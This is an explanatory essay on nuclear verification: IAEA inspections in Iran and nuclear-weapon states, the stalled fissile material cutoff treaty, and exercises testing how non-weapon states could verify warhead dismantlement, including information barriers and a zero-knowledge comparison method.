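Better figures exist for Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC. It has carried out more than 3,600 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced. The total is about five times the number of IAEA inspections that the Oak Ridge paper counted in the United States over a similar period. Argentina and Brazil have five power reactors, compared with more than 90 in the United States. The IAEA also inspects both countries.

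Iran was the other state that received exceptional attention. It has declared 22 nuclear facilities. In June 2025 its government said 125 IAEA inspectors were approved to work there, though only a few would have been in the country at any one time. Iran had already reduced their access by then, removing monitoring cameras in 2022 and barring several experienced inspectors in 2023.

### Iran after the attacks

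On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its work and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency replied that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

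Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station at the end of August. An agreement signed in Cairo on 9 September set out procedures for inspecting the other sites. By November, Iran had let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the IAEA (2025), but they never reached the bombed facilities. When the Board passed another resolution critical of Iran on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

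The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA halted all its field verification there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that verification resumed only at Bushehr, with an inspection on 1–3 June. The agency estimates that before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, and it no longer knows where this material is.

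In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while facing military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

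Iran was already failing to explain the uranium traces long before the bombing. Inspectors lost access to the damaged sites when the bombing began, and Iran's refusals have prolonged that loss. The two attacking states each had only one facility under IAEA safeguards in 2024, the American store and an Israeli research reactor. The IAEA penalized neither state for attacking inspected plants, although its member states had repeatedly described such attacks as violations of international law.

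### Should inspectors visit nuclear-weapon states more?

In April 2025, the Non-Aligned Movement repeated its demand for full safeguards in nuclear-weapon states. A smaller group that includes Japan and Germany has asked only for wider use of the existing offers. Both groups argue mainly from fairness. Indonesia, which has accepted the Additional Protocol, told a preparatory meeting for the NPT review conference that exempting any material or facilities from safeguards was fundamentally incompatible with the protocol's purpose.

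In the 1980s some governments also made a practical argument that IAEA inspections gave extra confidence that a country was protecting its nuclear material from terrorists. This benefit does not depend on whether the country has bombs. Von Baeckmann also thought inspections taught officials in nuclear-weapon states how safeguards worked and got them used to international verification.

The reply is that the money would do more good elsewhere. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, the IAEA's January 2026 appeal for funds, describes a growing workload and continuing budget constraints. As a rough illustration, the agency's 3,000 verifications at 1,300 sites average about 2.3 per site a year. At that rate, the 300 or so American facilities would need about 700 visits a year, as many as the United States received in its first three and a half decades of inspections. This would raise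 the worldwide total by nearly a quarter, without any extra visits to China, France, Russia or the United Kingdom.

Cost is a strong argument against funding the visits from the agency's present budget, but a weaker one if the nuclear-weapon states pay, as owners of chemical weapons had to. The 700 visits would cost little compared with a nuclear arsenal. Cost also has little to do with Iran, because inspectors are ready to go there but lack access.

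Even if inspecting American power stations cost nothing, it would reveal nothing about the American arsenal. Any benefit would have to come from other countries' reactions, and there is little evidence of one. Brazil does not accept the Additional Protocol as an obligation, and cites a 2010 conference text under which every state should adopt full safeguards and the protocol once nuclear weapons have been eliminated. It is also building a nuclear submarine and wants to protect the submarine's secrets, so it might well refuse the protocol even if inspectors visited every American reactor.

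A cheaper reform would be for the IAEA to publish the number of inspections and inspector-days in each nuclear-weapon state, as France already does for itself. This would need no new visits and would let other countries judge whether the promise of equal treatment still has any practical effect.

### The 2026 review conference drafts

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 was an opportunity to ask nuclear-weapon states to open more facilities to inspection. It produced five drafts of a final document, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a blog article, compares the drafts' main passages on safeguards. None of the passages it reproduces contains such a request.

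The drafts added pressure mostly on non-weapon states. The first draft called a comprehensive safeguards agreement together with an Additional Protocol the "enhanced verification standard", but only for non-weapon states that had both. Later drafts dropped the phrase. The last one called concluding a protocol a voluntary, sovereign decision and encouraged states without one to bring it into force. All five nuclear-weapon states already had protocols, however limited, so this appeal did not apply to them. The last draft also urged every party to give the IAEA enough money and political support, but did not specify where the agency should spend the money.

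The drafts' treatment of Iran changed more. The first noted grave concern about attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities and mentioned the Board's finding against Iran. The last urged all states not to attack peaceful nuclear facilities but no longer named Iran as a victim. Its disputed sentence singled out Iran, saying that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", although every non-weapon state has made that promise.

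Nuclear-weapon states also faced weaker demands for openness about their arsenals by the end. An opinion article in InDepthNews (2026) reports that the final draft removed a requirement for "equal" transparency among them and only "recalled" disarmament commitments from earlier conferences that a previous version had reaffirmed. The draft kept one modest gain. According to Flatoff and Kimball, it would have set aside time at the next conference for other countries to discuss the nuclear-weapon states' national reports with them in person. Diplomats would have asked the questions, with no inspectors involved. This provision failed with the rest of the document on 22 May, and the next review conference is due in 2031.

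## 1993 to 2026: the dispute over verifying a ban on fissile material production

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and governments need specialised plants to make either one. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. A Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty would ban making these materials for weapons. Diplomats have discussed one since 1993 without starting serious work on a text.

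The IAEA already inspects non-weapon states, so new inspections under a cutoff treaty would fall almost entirely on the nine nuclear-armed states: the five recognized by the NPT, plus India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. A verified cutoff would require inspections at every enrichment and reprocessing plant they run, whereas the NPT's five now choose which plants to offer for inspection.

### A mandate that left out the hardest question

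President Clinton proposed the ban at the United Nations in September 1993. That December the General Assembly called for a treaty that would be "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable". The task went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 members include every state with nuclear weapons. It works by consensus, so any member can block the start of negotiations.

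Gerald Shannon, Canada's ambassador, spent more than a year looking for terms everyone could accept. *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) sets out a mandate that repeats the General Assembly's wording. Shannon also recorded that some delegations wanted to discuss only future production, while others wanted to include material that states had already made. The mandate lets any delegation raise the question of existing material once talks begin.

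Supporters of a narrow treaty saw it as a first step. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, they wanted to permanently cap military production of fissile material in the five nuclear-weapon states and to place India, Israel and Pakistan under some inspection.

After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American pressure on them helped make it possible to form a negotiating committee that August. Some members objected even to the nickname "FMCT committee", short for "fissile material cutoff treaty", because "cutoff" seemed to exclude existing stocks from the treaty. The talks broke up within weeks (Boese, 2004, *Bush Shifts Fissile Material Ban Policy*).

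### The American case against inspections

In January 1999 Michael Guhin, an American arms control official, said that routine monitoring of all production plants and newly made material, backed by challenge inspections, could verify the ban effectively. But on 29 July 2004 the American ambassador in Geneva announced that a policy review had raised serious doubts about whether effective verification was achievable, according to the text in Sanders (2004), in *'[E]ffective verification of an FMCT is not achievable'*. By then Guhin was the State Department's lead official on the subject. Boese asked another official why the assessment had changed and got no answer.

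The best American argument concerned plutonium made before the ban. If inspectors find undeclared plutonium in Japan, they have found a violation. Sanders (2004) argued in *US Approach to the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* that in a country that made tonnes of plutonium before the ban, inspectors would still have to prove when the country made the undeclared plutonium and for what purpose.

Chemistry can help with the date. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purifying the plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again:

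americium-241 atoms ÷ plutonium-241 atoms ≈ 2^(years since purification ÷ 14.3) − 1

A sample with 62 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241 is about ten years old, and one with five is about a year old. In 1992 the IAEA used these ratios to show that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

But the method shows when plutonium was last purified, not when it was first produced. Suppose the ban is five years old and inspectors find plutonium purified last year. The government can say it was purifying old warhead material. Inspectors would need records from a weapons plant to check this, so Sanders was right that dating alone might not settle the matter.

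The United States also argued that thorough inspections would expose secrets and cost too much, and that weak ones would create false confidence. Its *White Paper on a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2006) defines effective verification as the ability to judge compliance "with a high level of confidence" and concludes that no set of inspections could provide that ability.

That standard is stricter than it needs to be for a country with thousands of warheads. One bomb's worth of undeclared plutonium would transform a non-weapon state's position but hardly affect the balance between the United States and Russia. Either country would have to make tonnes to change that balance, and production on that scale is much harder to hide. Pakistan and Israel have far smaller arsenals, so inspectors there would have to look for smaller amounts.

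The Arms Control Association called the new American policy "trust, but don't verify", and several American allies rejected it. Canada and Japan stood by the Shannon mandate, and British officials also favoured verification.

### A treaty without inspectors

In May 2006 the United States presented its *Draft Treaty on the Cessation of Production of Fissile Material* (2006), the first full draft from any country. It would have banned new production for weapons for 15 years, with any extension requiring consensus. It covered uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more and nearly all plutonium. Russia has proposed a narrower definition, covering only uranium and plutonium with more than 90 per cent of the isotopes best suited to weapons. That definition would leave out uranium enriched to 85 per cent.

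The American draft provided for no inspections. Each party could use information from its own "national means and methods". Unlike the wording of the nuclear test ban, this phrase omits the word "technical", so it might include reports from spies. A country with a complaint could consult the accused country, ask for a meeting of all the parties or go to the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

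Ratification by those five states would have been enough to bring the treaty into force. Four of them had already declared that they had stopped producing fissile material for weapons, and China had reportedly stopped too. India and Pakistan were apparently still producing it. The treaty could therefore have taken effect without stopping production anywhere.

American officials defended omitting inspections as a way to save time, since years of talks about verification would let current producers keep producing material. The concern was fair, but the draft did not speed anything up, and omitting inspections did nothing to settle a dispute over weapons in outer space. According to *Time for a Fissban* (Rissanen, 2006), China and Russia had been insisting on parallel work on those weapons, and the United States argued when presenting the draft that such packages would never succeed.

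### Focused and comprehensive inspection

Australia proposed keeping inspections but limiting them. Its ambassador wanted a "focused approach" that covered only highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium made after the ban, and the plants that produce them (Tyson 2004). The comprehensive alternative would put the whole civil nuclear industry under safeguards close to those applied in non-weapon states.

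| | Focused design | Comprehensive design |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and others that handle newly made fissile material | The same plants, plus civil reactors, ordinary fuel factories and spent fuel stores |
| Material | Highly enriched uranium and plutonium made after the ban | Also natural and low-enriched uranium, and plutonium still inside used fuel |
| New burden on non-weapon states | Very little | Very little |
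| New burden on states with nuclear weapons | Heavy at a few plants | Heavy at those plants, lighter at many others |
| Main gaps | Secret plants, and spent fuel sent to them | Secret plants supplied from undeclared sources |

Neither design would automatically cover material made before the ban. The focused design follows the American draft's definition of production, under which plutonium counts as produced only once a plant separates it from used fuel. Power reactors create plutonium as they run, but nobody can use it in a bomb without reprocessing the fuel, so inspectors don't need to inspect the reactors as long as they know about every reprocessing plant.

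If they do not, the gap is serious, because a government could move used fuel from an uninspected reactor to a hidden plant. Under the comprehensive design, inspectors would count the fuel assemblies and might notice that some were missing. Both designs need a right to visit undeclared sites to find hidden plants. Guhin's 1999 plan relied on challenge inspections for this, but no state is known to have requested one under the CWC.

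The 2006 white paper objects to the cost of extensive verification but gives no figure. The number of visits is a rough guide to that cost. Only a few of the American facilities offered to the IAEA enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Visiting ten such plants monthly would take 120 visits a year, compared with about 700 for the whole list. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because a working reprocessing plant may need inspectors continuously, while a power reactor needs only occasional visits. Closed plants are cheaper to check, and the United States told the conference in 2004 that it had shut its military production plants.

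The comprehensive design would make verification more equal, because an American power station would face much the same inspections as a Japanese one. The focused design sends inspectors where a violation is most likely, and its narrower scope makes it easier for a great power to accept. If the aim is to stop weapons production, the focused design with a strong right to visit undeclared sites looks like the better choice.

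### Submarine fuel made after the ban

Submarine fuel is a problem for both designs. Some navies fuel their reactors with highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. The American white paper says production for this purpose could continue. Boese reports that the United States and other countries opposed giving inspectors access to plants that supply naval fuel.

Suppose that two years after the ban takes effect, a nuclear-weapon state makes 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 93 per cent for submarine reactors. This is lawful as long as none of it goes into weapons. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. This batch contains 930 kg of uranium-235, enough for about 37 bombs.

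At the enrichment plant, inspectors have a fairly good view. Natural uranium is about 0.711 per cent uranium-235. If the waste still contains 0.3 per cent, the plant needs:

1 tonne × (93 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 226 tonnes of natural uranium

Under either design, inspectors can weigh the uranium that goes in and comes out, and check that the figures agree. They need managed access here, so that the operator can hide how its centrifuges are built while letting inspectors measure the uranium.

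The uranium then goes to the naval fuel factory, where the shape and composition of the fuel are military secrets. Inspectors could stay outside the secret area and check everything that crosses its boundary. They might weigh sealed containers of uranium on the way in, then count finished reactor cores and measure scrap on the way out.

The factory might report 950 kg of uranium in the cores and 50 kg in scrap. The inspectors could confirm the scrap but would not be allowed to measure the cores. About 27 kg of this uranium is enough for one bomb, less than 3 per cent of the amount reported in the cores. Counting the cores would not reveal whether the factory had diverted that much. An information barrier, which would measure a core and show only whether it contained the declared amount, might detect the diversion if the navy allowed its use.

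The cores may stay inside submarines for decades. Inspectors could watch a covered core enter the hull and put a seal on the reactor compartment, but a navy might refuse even that, leaving inspectors to take the government's word for where the uranium went.

The comprehensive design helps earlier in the supply chain, not at the fuel factory. To make one more tonne of submarine-grade uranium in secret, the state would need 226 more tonnes of natural uranium, and inspectors at the civil plants that purify it might notice the loss.

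Treating the great powers the same as non-weapon states would not solve this problem either, because a non-weapon state may also take uranium out of safeguards for submarines. Changing the fuel would work better. French submarines run on low-enriched uranium, which is below the American draft's 20 per cent threshold. The American navy uses highly enriched uranium from old military stocks and would not need new production for decades. However, a treaty limited to new material would not cover those stocks.

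### Pakistan and the existing stocks

In April 2009 President Obama reversed American policy and said the United States would seek a verifiable treaty. The following month the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations on Shannon's terms. Pakistan then blocked the programme.

Pakistan objects that a ban covering only future production would make its disadvantage against India permanent. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, Pakistan told the UN in October 2025 that such a treaty "seeks to perpetuate existing asymmetries" and would be "cost-free for its proponents". The second charge is largely true of the United States, Russia, Britain and France, which stopped production long ago and still have large stocks.

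Pakistan's case against India is less simple, because outside estimates give the two countries similar numbers of warheads. The dispute is mostly about what India could build later. India has separated plutonium from power reactors that are not under safeguards, and the American draft would have left that plutonium available for weapons because it banned only the use of newly made material.

A made-up example shows why Pakistan's position is also risky for Pakistan. Country A has 8 tonnes of plutonium and country B has 4. At 8 kg a bomb, that is enough for 1,000 and 500 bombs respectively. A ban today would fix the gap at 500. Without one, if A makes 400 kg a year and B makes 200, the gap grows by 25 bombs a year. B gains by refusing only if it expects to outproduce A, or if its refusal persuades A to negotiate over its existing stock.

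In October 2025, India announced that it was about to load fuel into a new reactor at Kalpakkam. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace says the reactor could substantially increase India's plutonium output. Pakistan's refusal leaves both countries free to keep producing, so India could widen the gap that Pakistan complains about.

A treaty that included existing stocks could require every state to declare its old material, forbid the use of civil plutonium in weapons, or make states with more material give some up. Only the last option would directly reduce India's lead. Supporters of these broader versions tend to drop "cutoff" and say "Fissile Material Treaty", according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*.

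This dispute is about what states must give up, and better inspections cannot settle it. Pakistan still said no after the United States dropped its objection to verification in 2009, which is good evidence of this. A state that wants broader obligations also may not want more inspectors. Boese lists Pakistan, China and France among the countries worried about intrusive or expensive verification, although all three had endorsed a verifiable treaty.

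The two disputes affect each other. If every state had to declare its old stocks, undeclared plutonium would be a violation whatever its age, and the problem Sanders raised about production dates would mostly disappear. But inspectors would then have to check the declarations, including material inside warheads.

### Expert groups and the position in 2026

With talks in Geneva deadlocked, the General Assembly set up a group of experts from 25 countries, which met for a total of eight weeks in 2014 and 2015. According to UNODA, the group was to "contribute to but not negotiate" a treaty. Its report describes a range of views on how a treaty's scope, definitions and verification would depend on one another, according to the United Nations summary. In *The Group of Governmental Experts completed its mandate*, the Czech nuclear regulator SÚJB called the report the most thorough study of the subject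 up to then. A second group of 25 followed in 2017 and 2018 and was asked to recommend the main elements of a treaty. Pakistan was in neither group.

The great powers' positions have since moved further apart. In 2025 Russia said the idea had become largely obsolete, though it would join talks if others agreed to hold them. China said it supported a verifiable treaty on Shannon's terms, provided all the key countries took part, a condition that allows it to wait for Pakistan.

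China would also give up more under a ban than it would have in 2006. It has never declared a moratorium on production for weapons, although most assessments hold that it is not producing now. It is building two fast-breeder reactors, a type that can make more plutonium than it uses. China describes them as civilian, but the Pentagon said in 2025 that once running they would restore China's ability to make weapons-grade plutonium. Inspectors at the plants that reprocess their fuel could check whether the plutonium stayed in civil use.

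The American position is unclear. In September 2025 the United States was among twelve countries that urged the conference to begin negotiations immediately and "without any preconditions". Later that year it abstained when the General Assembly voted on a decision that only put the treaty on the next year's agenda. The decision passed by 166 votes to 2, with Iran and Pakistan against and 9 abstentions. China and Russia also abstained, while Britain, France and India voted in favour. Cuba abstained because it thought a ban on production alone was insufficient, according to a United Nations transcript.

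The Conference on Disarmament acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" in a 2022 decision reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. In August 2026 Pakistan became president for the last part of the year's session, responsible for steering talks on the annual report, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026). The presidency rotates among the members and gave Pakistan no new power to block a treaty, since every member already has a veto.

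## 1996 to 2026: testing whether non-weapon states can verify warhead dismantlement

A fissile material treaty covering existing stocks would require inspectors to check plutonium that is still inside warheads, which no treaty has yet allowed. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, the United States says it dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023, and other countries have to trust that figure.

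Verifying that warheads have been destroyed is harder than counting them. Under New START, Russia had nothing to gain by passing off a dummy as a warhead, but in dismantlement a government could cheat by presenting a dummy for destruction and keeping the real warhead. Inspectors therefore need to confirm that the object is genuine, and the obvious ways of doing so would also reveal how it works.

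Under Article I of the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state may not help a non-weapon state make nuclear weapons, and under Article II a non-weapon state may not seek or receive such help. A Norwegian inspector who learned the shape and mass of a plutonium core could put both Norway and the inspected state in breach. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* argues that there may be no way to prove a weapon is genuine without opening it, so inspectors have to accept some uncertainty.

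### The inspectors' tools

Inspectors can follow a container without knowing much about its contents. They attach a tag that identifies it and a seal that shows if anyone has opened it, and check both at every later stage. They also sweep the empty workshop with radiation detectors before and after the work, in case someone has hidden plutonium there. Together these measures form a chain of custody, which, if good, shows that the same object went from the store to the workshop, but not what that object was.

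Inspectors can measure attributes, a few agreed properties that the plutonium in a warhead should have. For example, a container might pass if it holds at least 2 kg of plutonium, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. A container with 3 kg that is 94 per cent plutonium-239 and 6 per cent plutonium-240 has a ratio of about 16 and would pass. The same amount of plutonium from a power reactor might be 60 per cent plutonium-239 and 24 per cent plutonium-240, a ratio of 2.5, and would fail. But a 3 kg lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass, even if it had never been part of a warhead.

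A template test is harder to fool. Inspectors record the radiation pattern of a warhead they already accept as genuine, then check that other warheads of the same type match it, which a plain lump would not. But the recorded pattern is secret, so the two sides have to store it where inspectors cannot read it and the host cannot alter it. The reference warhead also has to be real, because if the host supplies a dummy, every identical dummy will pass.

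Both methods produce data that could reveal part of the weapon's design. An information barrier keeps the data inside the measuring device and shows inspectors only a result, such as a green or red light.

The light is useful only if both sides trust the device behind it. The host worries that the device stores or transmits more than it shows, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green for anything. Both sides have to be able to examine the same design, because the host would not let the inspectors' own device near a warhead and the inspectors would not trust the host's. They can build the device from simple commercial parts, make spare copies of each part, and let the inspectors choose which copies go into it and which they take away to check.

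### Russia, the United States and the IAEA, 1996 to 2002

In 1996 Russia, the United States and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to design inspections for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons but whose form was still secret. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels of ambition that the participants considered. The least ambitious was to inspect only material with no secrets left in it, and the most ambitious was to start inspecting when warheads came off their missiles.

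They chose a middle option, in which inspectors would check secret material, including intact warhead parts, but would not try to establish that it came from a warhead. Going further would have put more secrets at risk and forced the IAEA to decide whether it could trust a template. The participants settled on three attributes for plutonium: its presence, the tenfold ratio used in the example above, and a minimum mass agreed for each site. The device would measure gamma rays, whose energies differ by isotope, and neutrons, which help show how much plutonium there is. A watchdog circuit would shut the device down if anyone opened it.

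Each device had to come from the country that would use it. The IAEA planned to test it with plutonium samples, some of which should pass and some fail. Even so, proving to the inspectors that a host-built device gave true results remained the agency's most challenging task, according to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001). *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, lists this among the problems the project left unresolved.

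The legal terms would have changed the American and Russian verification burden more than the technology did. In 1993 the United States placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under its voluntary offer, but it could withdraw them at will. Under the new agreements, each state would still choose what to submit, but it could not later withdraw it or refuse inspections. The IAEA considered adding these terms to the existing voluntary offers but decided against it, partly because doing so might look like special treatment for nuclear-weapon states.

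The standard would still have been looser than in non-weapon states. The working group assumed that inspectors should be able to detect the loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock. Under a separate agreement in 2000, the two countries each committed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. One per cent of that is 340 kg, enough for about 42 bombs at 8 kg each, whereas inspectors in Japan try to detect the loss of enough material for one. A looser standard saves less work than one might expect. If a store held 1,000 containers and ten were fakes, inspectors would have to test about 260 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

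By November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model text. But the new Bush and Putin governments were less interested, and in 2002 the two countries closed the project and called it a success. Each could negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did. An American plutonium store at the Savannah River Site, one of the two places chosen for the first inspections, stayed under the voluntary offer.

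The working group, which included Russian and American officials, reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. That seems a little generous, since the problem of trusting the device was still unsolved. But the timing suggests that politics ended the project, because both governments had supported the same unfinished technology for six years.

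### Norway plays the nuclear power

In 2007, Britain and Norway began working together to find out whether a single non-weapon state, rather than the IAEA, could inspect a nuclear-weapon state. It was the first time a nuclear-weapon state and a non-weapon state had tried joint research in this field, according to the two countries' *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010).

Britain and Norway invented two countries. Torland, a nuclear power, had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invited inspectors from Luvania, a non-weapon state, to follow one of them. To avoid passing on secrets, Britain and Norway swapped roles, so Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania. The exercise took place in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, and the mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

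After a first visit in December 2008, the British inspectors returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantlement over several days. The hosts took the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads and read every note before it left the secure area. Norwegian staff operated all the equipment there while the inspectors watched.

The inspectors had to use seals that the hosts supplied and might have been able to copy, so they stuck glitter to each seal in clear adhesive. The flecks settled in a random pattern that nobody could reproduce. The inspectors photographed the pattern and later compared it with a new photograph, using software that switched between the two so that any change would blink.

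Both countries had built a version of a jointly designed information barrier. It compared the gamma rays from a sealed container with those expected from the declared material, then showed a green or red light and deleted the data. It showed green for the bomb's core all four times the inspectors used it.

Other parts of the exercise went less smoothly. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. The hosts covered some of the dismantlement tools, and any of these covers could have hidden plutonium. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts' staff, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

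Both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations, even though the hosts had lost sight of some inspectors and the inspectors could see several ways to cheat. The two governments recognised this problem and later worked with King's College London to study how inspectors form such judgements. The college distinguishes confidence, which rests on evidence, from trust, which is a belief about the other side's motives. The British and Norwegian teams became friendlier during the week, so some of their confidence may have been trust.

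In a British and American exercise in 2010 and 2011, by contrast, participants' confidence was easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which summarises a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

The inspectors in Norway could confirm that the same object had moved through the whole process, but not that it was an Odin bomb. Torland had supplied documents with serial numbers and dates, which a government able to build a convincing dummy could also forge. Norway and Britain call this the initialization problem and say it leaves the role of non-weapon states unclear at the first step, when the object is declared to be a weapon.

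### Norway inspects a British weapons site

In a December 2010 exercise, Britain and Norway took their real roles as weapon state and non-weapon state. To prepare for a later inspection, Norwegian inspectors visited an area of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment that was not connected with dismantlement. They learned much less than the British had in Norway.

The hosts refused to show building plans or explain how the warhead container was made. Without that information, the Norwegians could not judge whether a seal would hold or whether the hosts could fool a detector. Fire and explosives rules cut the Norwegians' time in the building and made it harder for them to talk to one another. They left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

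Real security rules and the hosts' instructions probably both explain some of the difference between the two exercises. The British team had orders to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. A government that had signed a treaty and wanted to prove its compliance might be more helpful. Norway and Britain concluded that inspectors should not depend on the host's help, and that detailed procedures agreed in advance would protect them if the host's attitude changed.

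Norway's position would also be weaker in a real inspection because it has no warheads and so, unlike the United States and Russia, could offer no access in return. Participants in the 2009 exercise thought Torland had the weaker bargaining position because it had issued the invitation, but a real government could withdraw an invitation unless a treaty prevented it.

After earlier tests with cobalt, Norway and Britain tested the information barrier on plutonium in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, using samples of a few hundred grams each with Euratom inspectors present. They then improved its accuracy and tried it on standard samples in 2014. By then it could check in a laboratory whether the share of plutonium-239 was above a set threshold. The team also wrote the device's software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier for a suspicious partner to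 check. Norway and Britain still describe the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

### Larger groups

Sweden and the United States joined Norway and Britain for an exercise called LETTERPRESS in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons store in England. The exercise covered the period between removing warheads from deployment and delivering them for dismantlement, according to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018). Inspectors also monitored warheads that would stay in service, which matters because a host could otherwise move warheads between the two groups.

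Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, report that the joint inspectorate succeeded and that both weapon and non-weapon states contributed. That success came within the rules of a role-play, and the report comes from within the partnership. The simulation does show that inspectors from several countries can work as one team, which the bilateral exercises could not test.

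France and Germany ran two Nuclear Disarmament Verification (NuDiVe) exercises at the Jülich research centre in Germany. *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, held in September 2019. It focused on inspection procedures and how hosts and inspectors dealt with each other. Experts from 13 countries took part, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, and a separate team evaluated the result.

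The second exercise, in April 2022, added more advanced measuring equipment. It involved seven inspectors and seven hosts from an imaginary nuclear power, according to the University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022). The mock warhead contained radioactive barium and californium, which give off gamma rays and neutrons, as plutonium does. France helped run the inspections without opening any of its own weapons sites.

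Both NuDiVe exercises were part of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which the United States launched in December 2014. By 2024 it included 30 countries and the European Union (Switzerland and the United States, *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, 2024). France, the United Kingdom and the United States are members.

The partnership first divided the dismantlement of a warhead into 14 steps and worked out what inspectors could check at each one. After discussing an imaginary inspection, the participants concluded that multilateral monitoring should be possible, although "tough challenges remain" (IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*). The second phase, from March 2018 to December 2019, included five exercises and technology demonstrations (NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report*).

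In the third phase, the members studied an invented country called Ipindovia, which has 500 warheads. One group worked out how to verify its reduction to zero, and another how to verify that it stayed at 500. The second task may well be harder, because a country that keeps 500 warheads has to admit inspectors to an arsenal it still relies on, and its bases still hold warhead secrets it needs to protect.

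The members met in Oslo in June 2025 and discussed further exercises on transporting warheads and greater use of national technical means. They planned to start a fourth phase in early 2026. The partnership says it has assembled a substantial set of tested methods for verifying reductions and limits.

Non-weapon states have contributed usefully to this work. Norwegian scientists helped design an information barrier, and the British said that their partners had challenged long-standing opinions. How well the methods protect secrets is less clear. Torland reported that the inspection had not compromised its national security, but the container held cobalt, which could not have revealed any weapon secrets.

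### Comparing warheads without recording them

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a way to use a template without storing a secret measurement. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from computer science. With such a proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that two warheads are the same.

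A machine fires neutrons through a warhead at a row of detectors. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons than light parts, so the counts form a shadow picture, which is secret. The host therefore loads each detector before the test with extra counts that exactly fill in the shadow. If the warhead matches, every detector ends up at the same total.

Suppose that total is 1,000 and there are three detectors. The fake in this example has lighter material in the middle.

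| Detector | Loaded by the host | Neutrons through a real warhead | Total | Neutrons through the fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Centre | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,150 |
| Right | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

Inspectors see only the totals, so they cannot work out from three readings of 1,000 how many neutrons passed through the centre of the real warhead. They can identify the fake because it produces a reading of 1,150.

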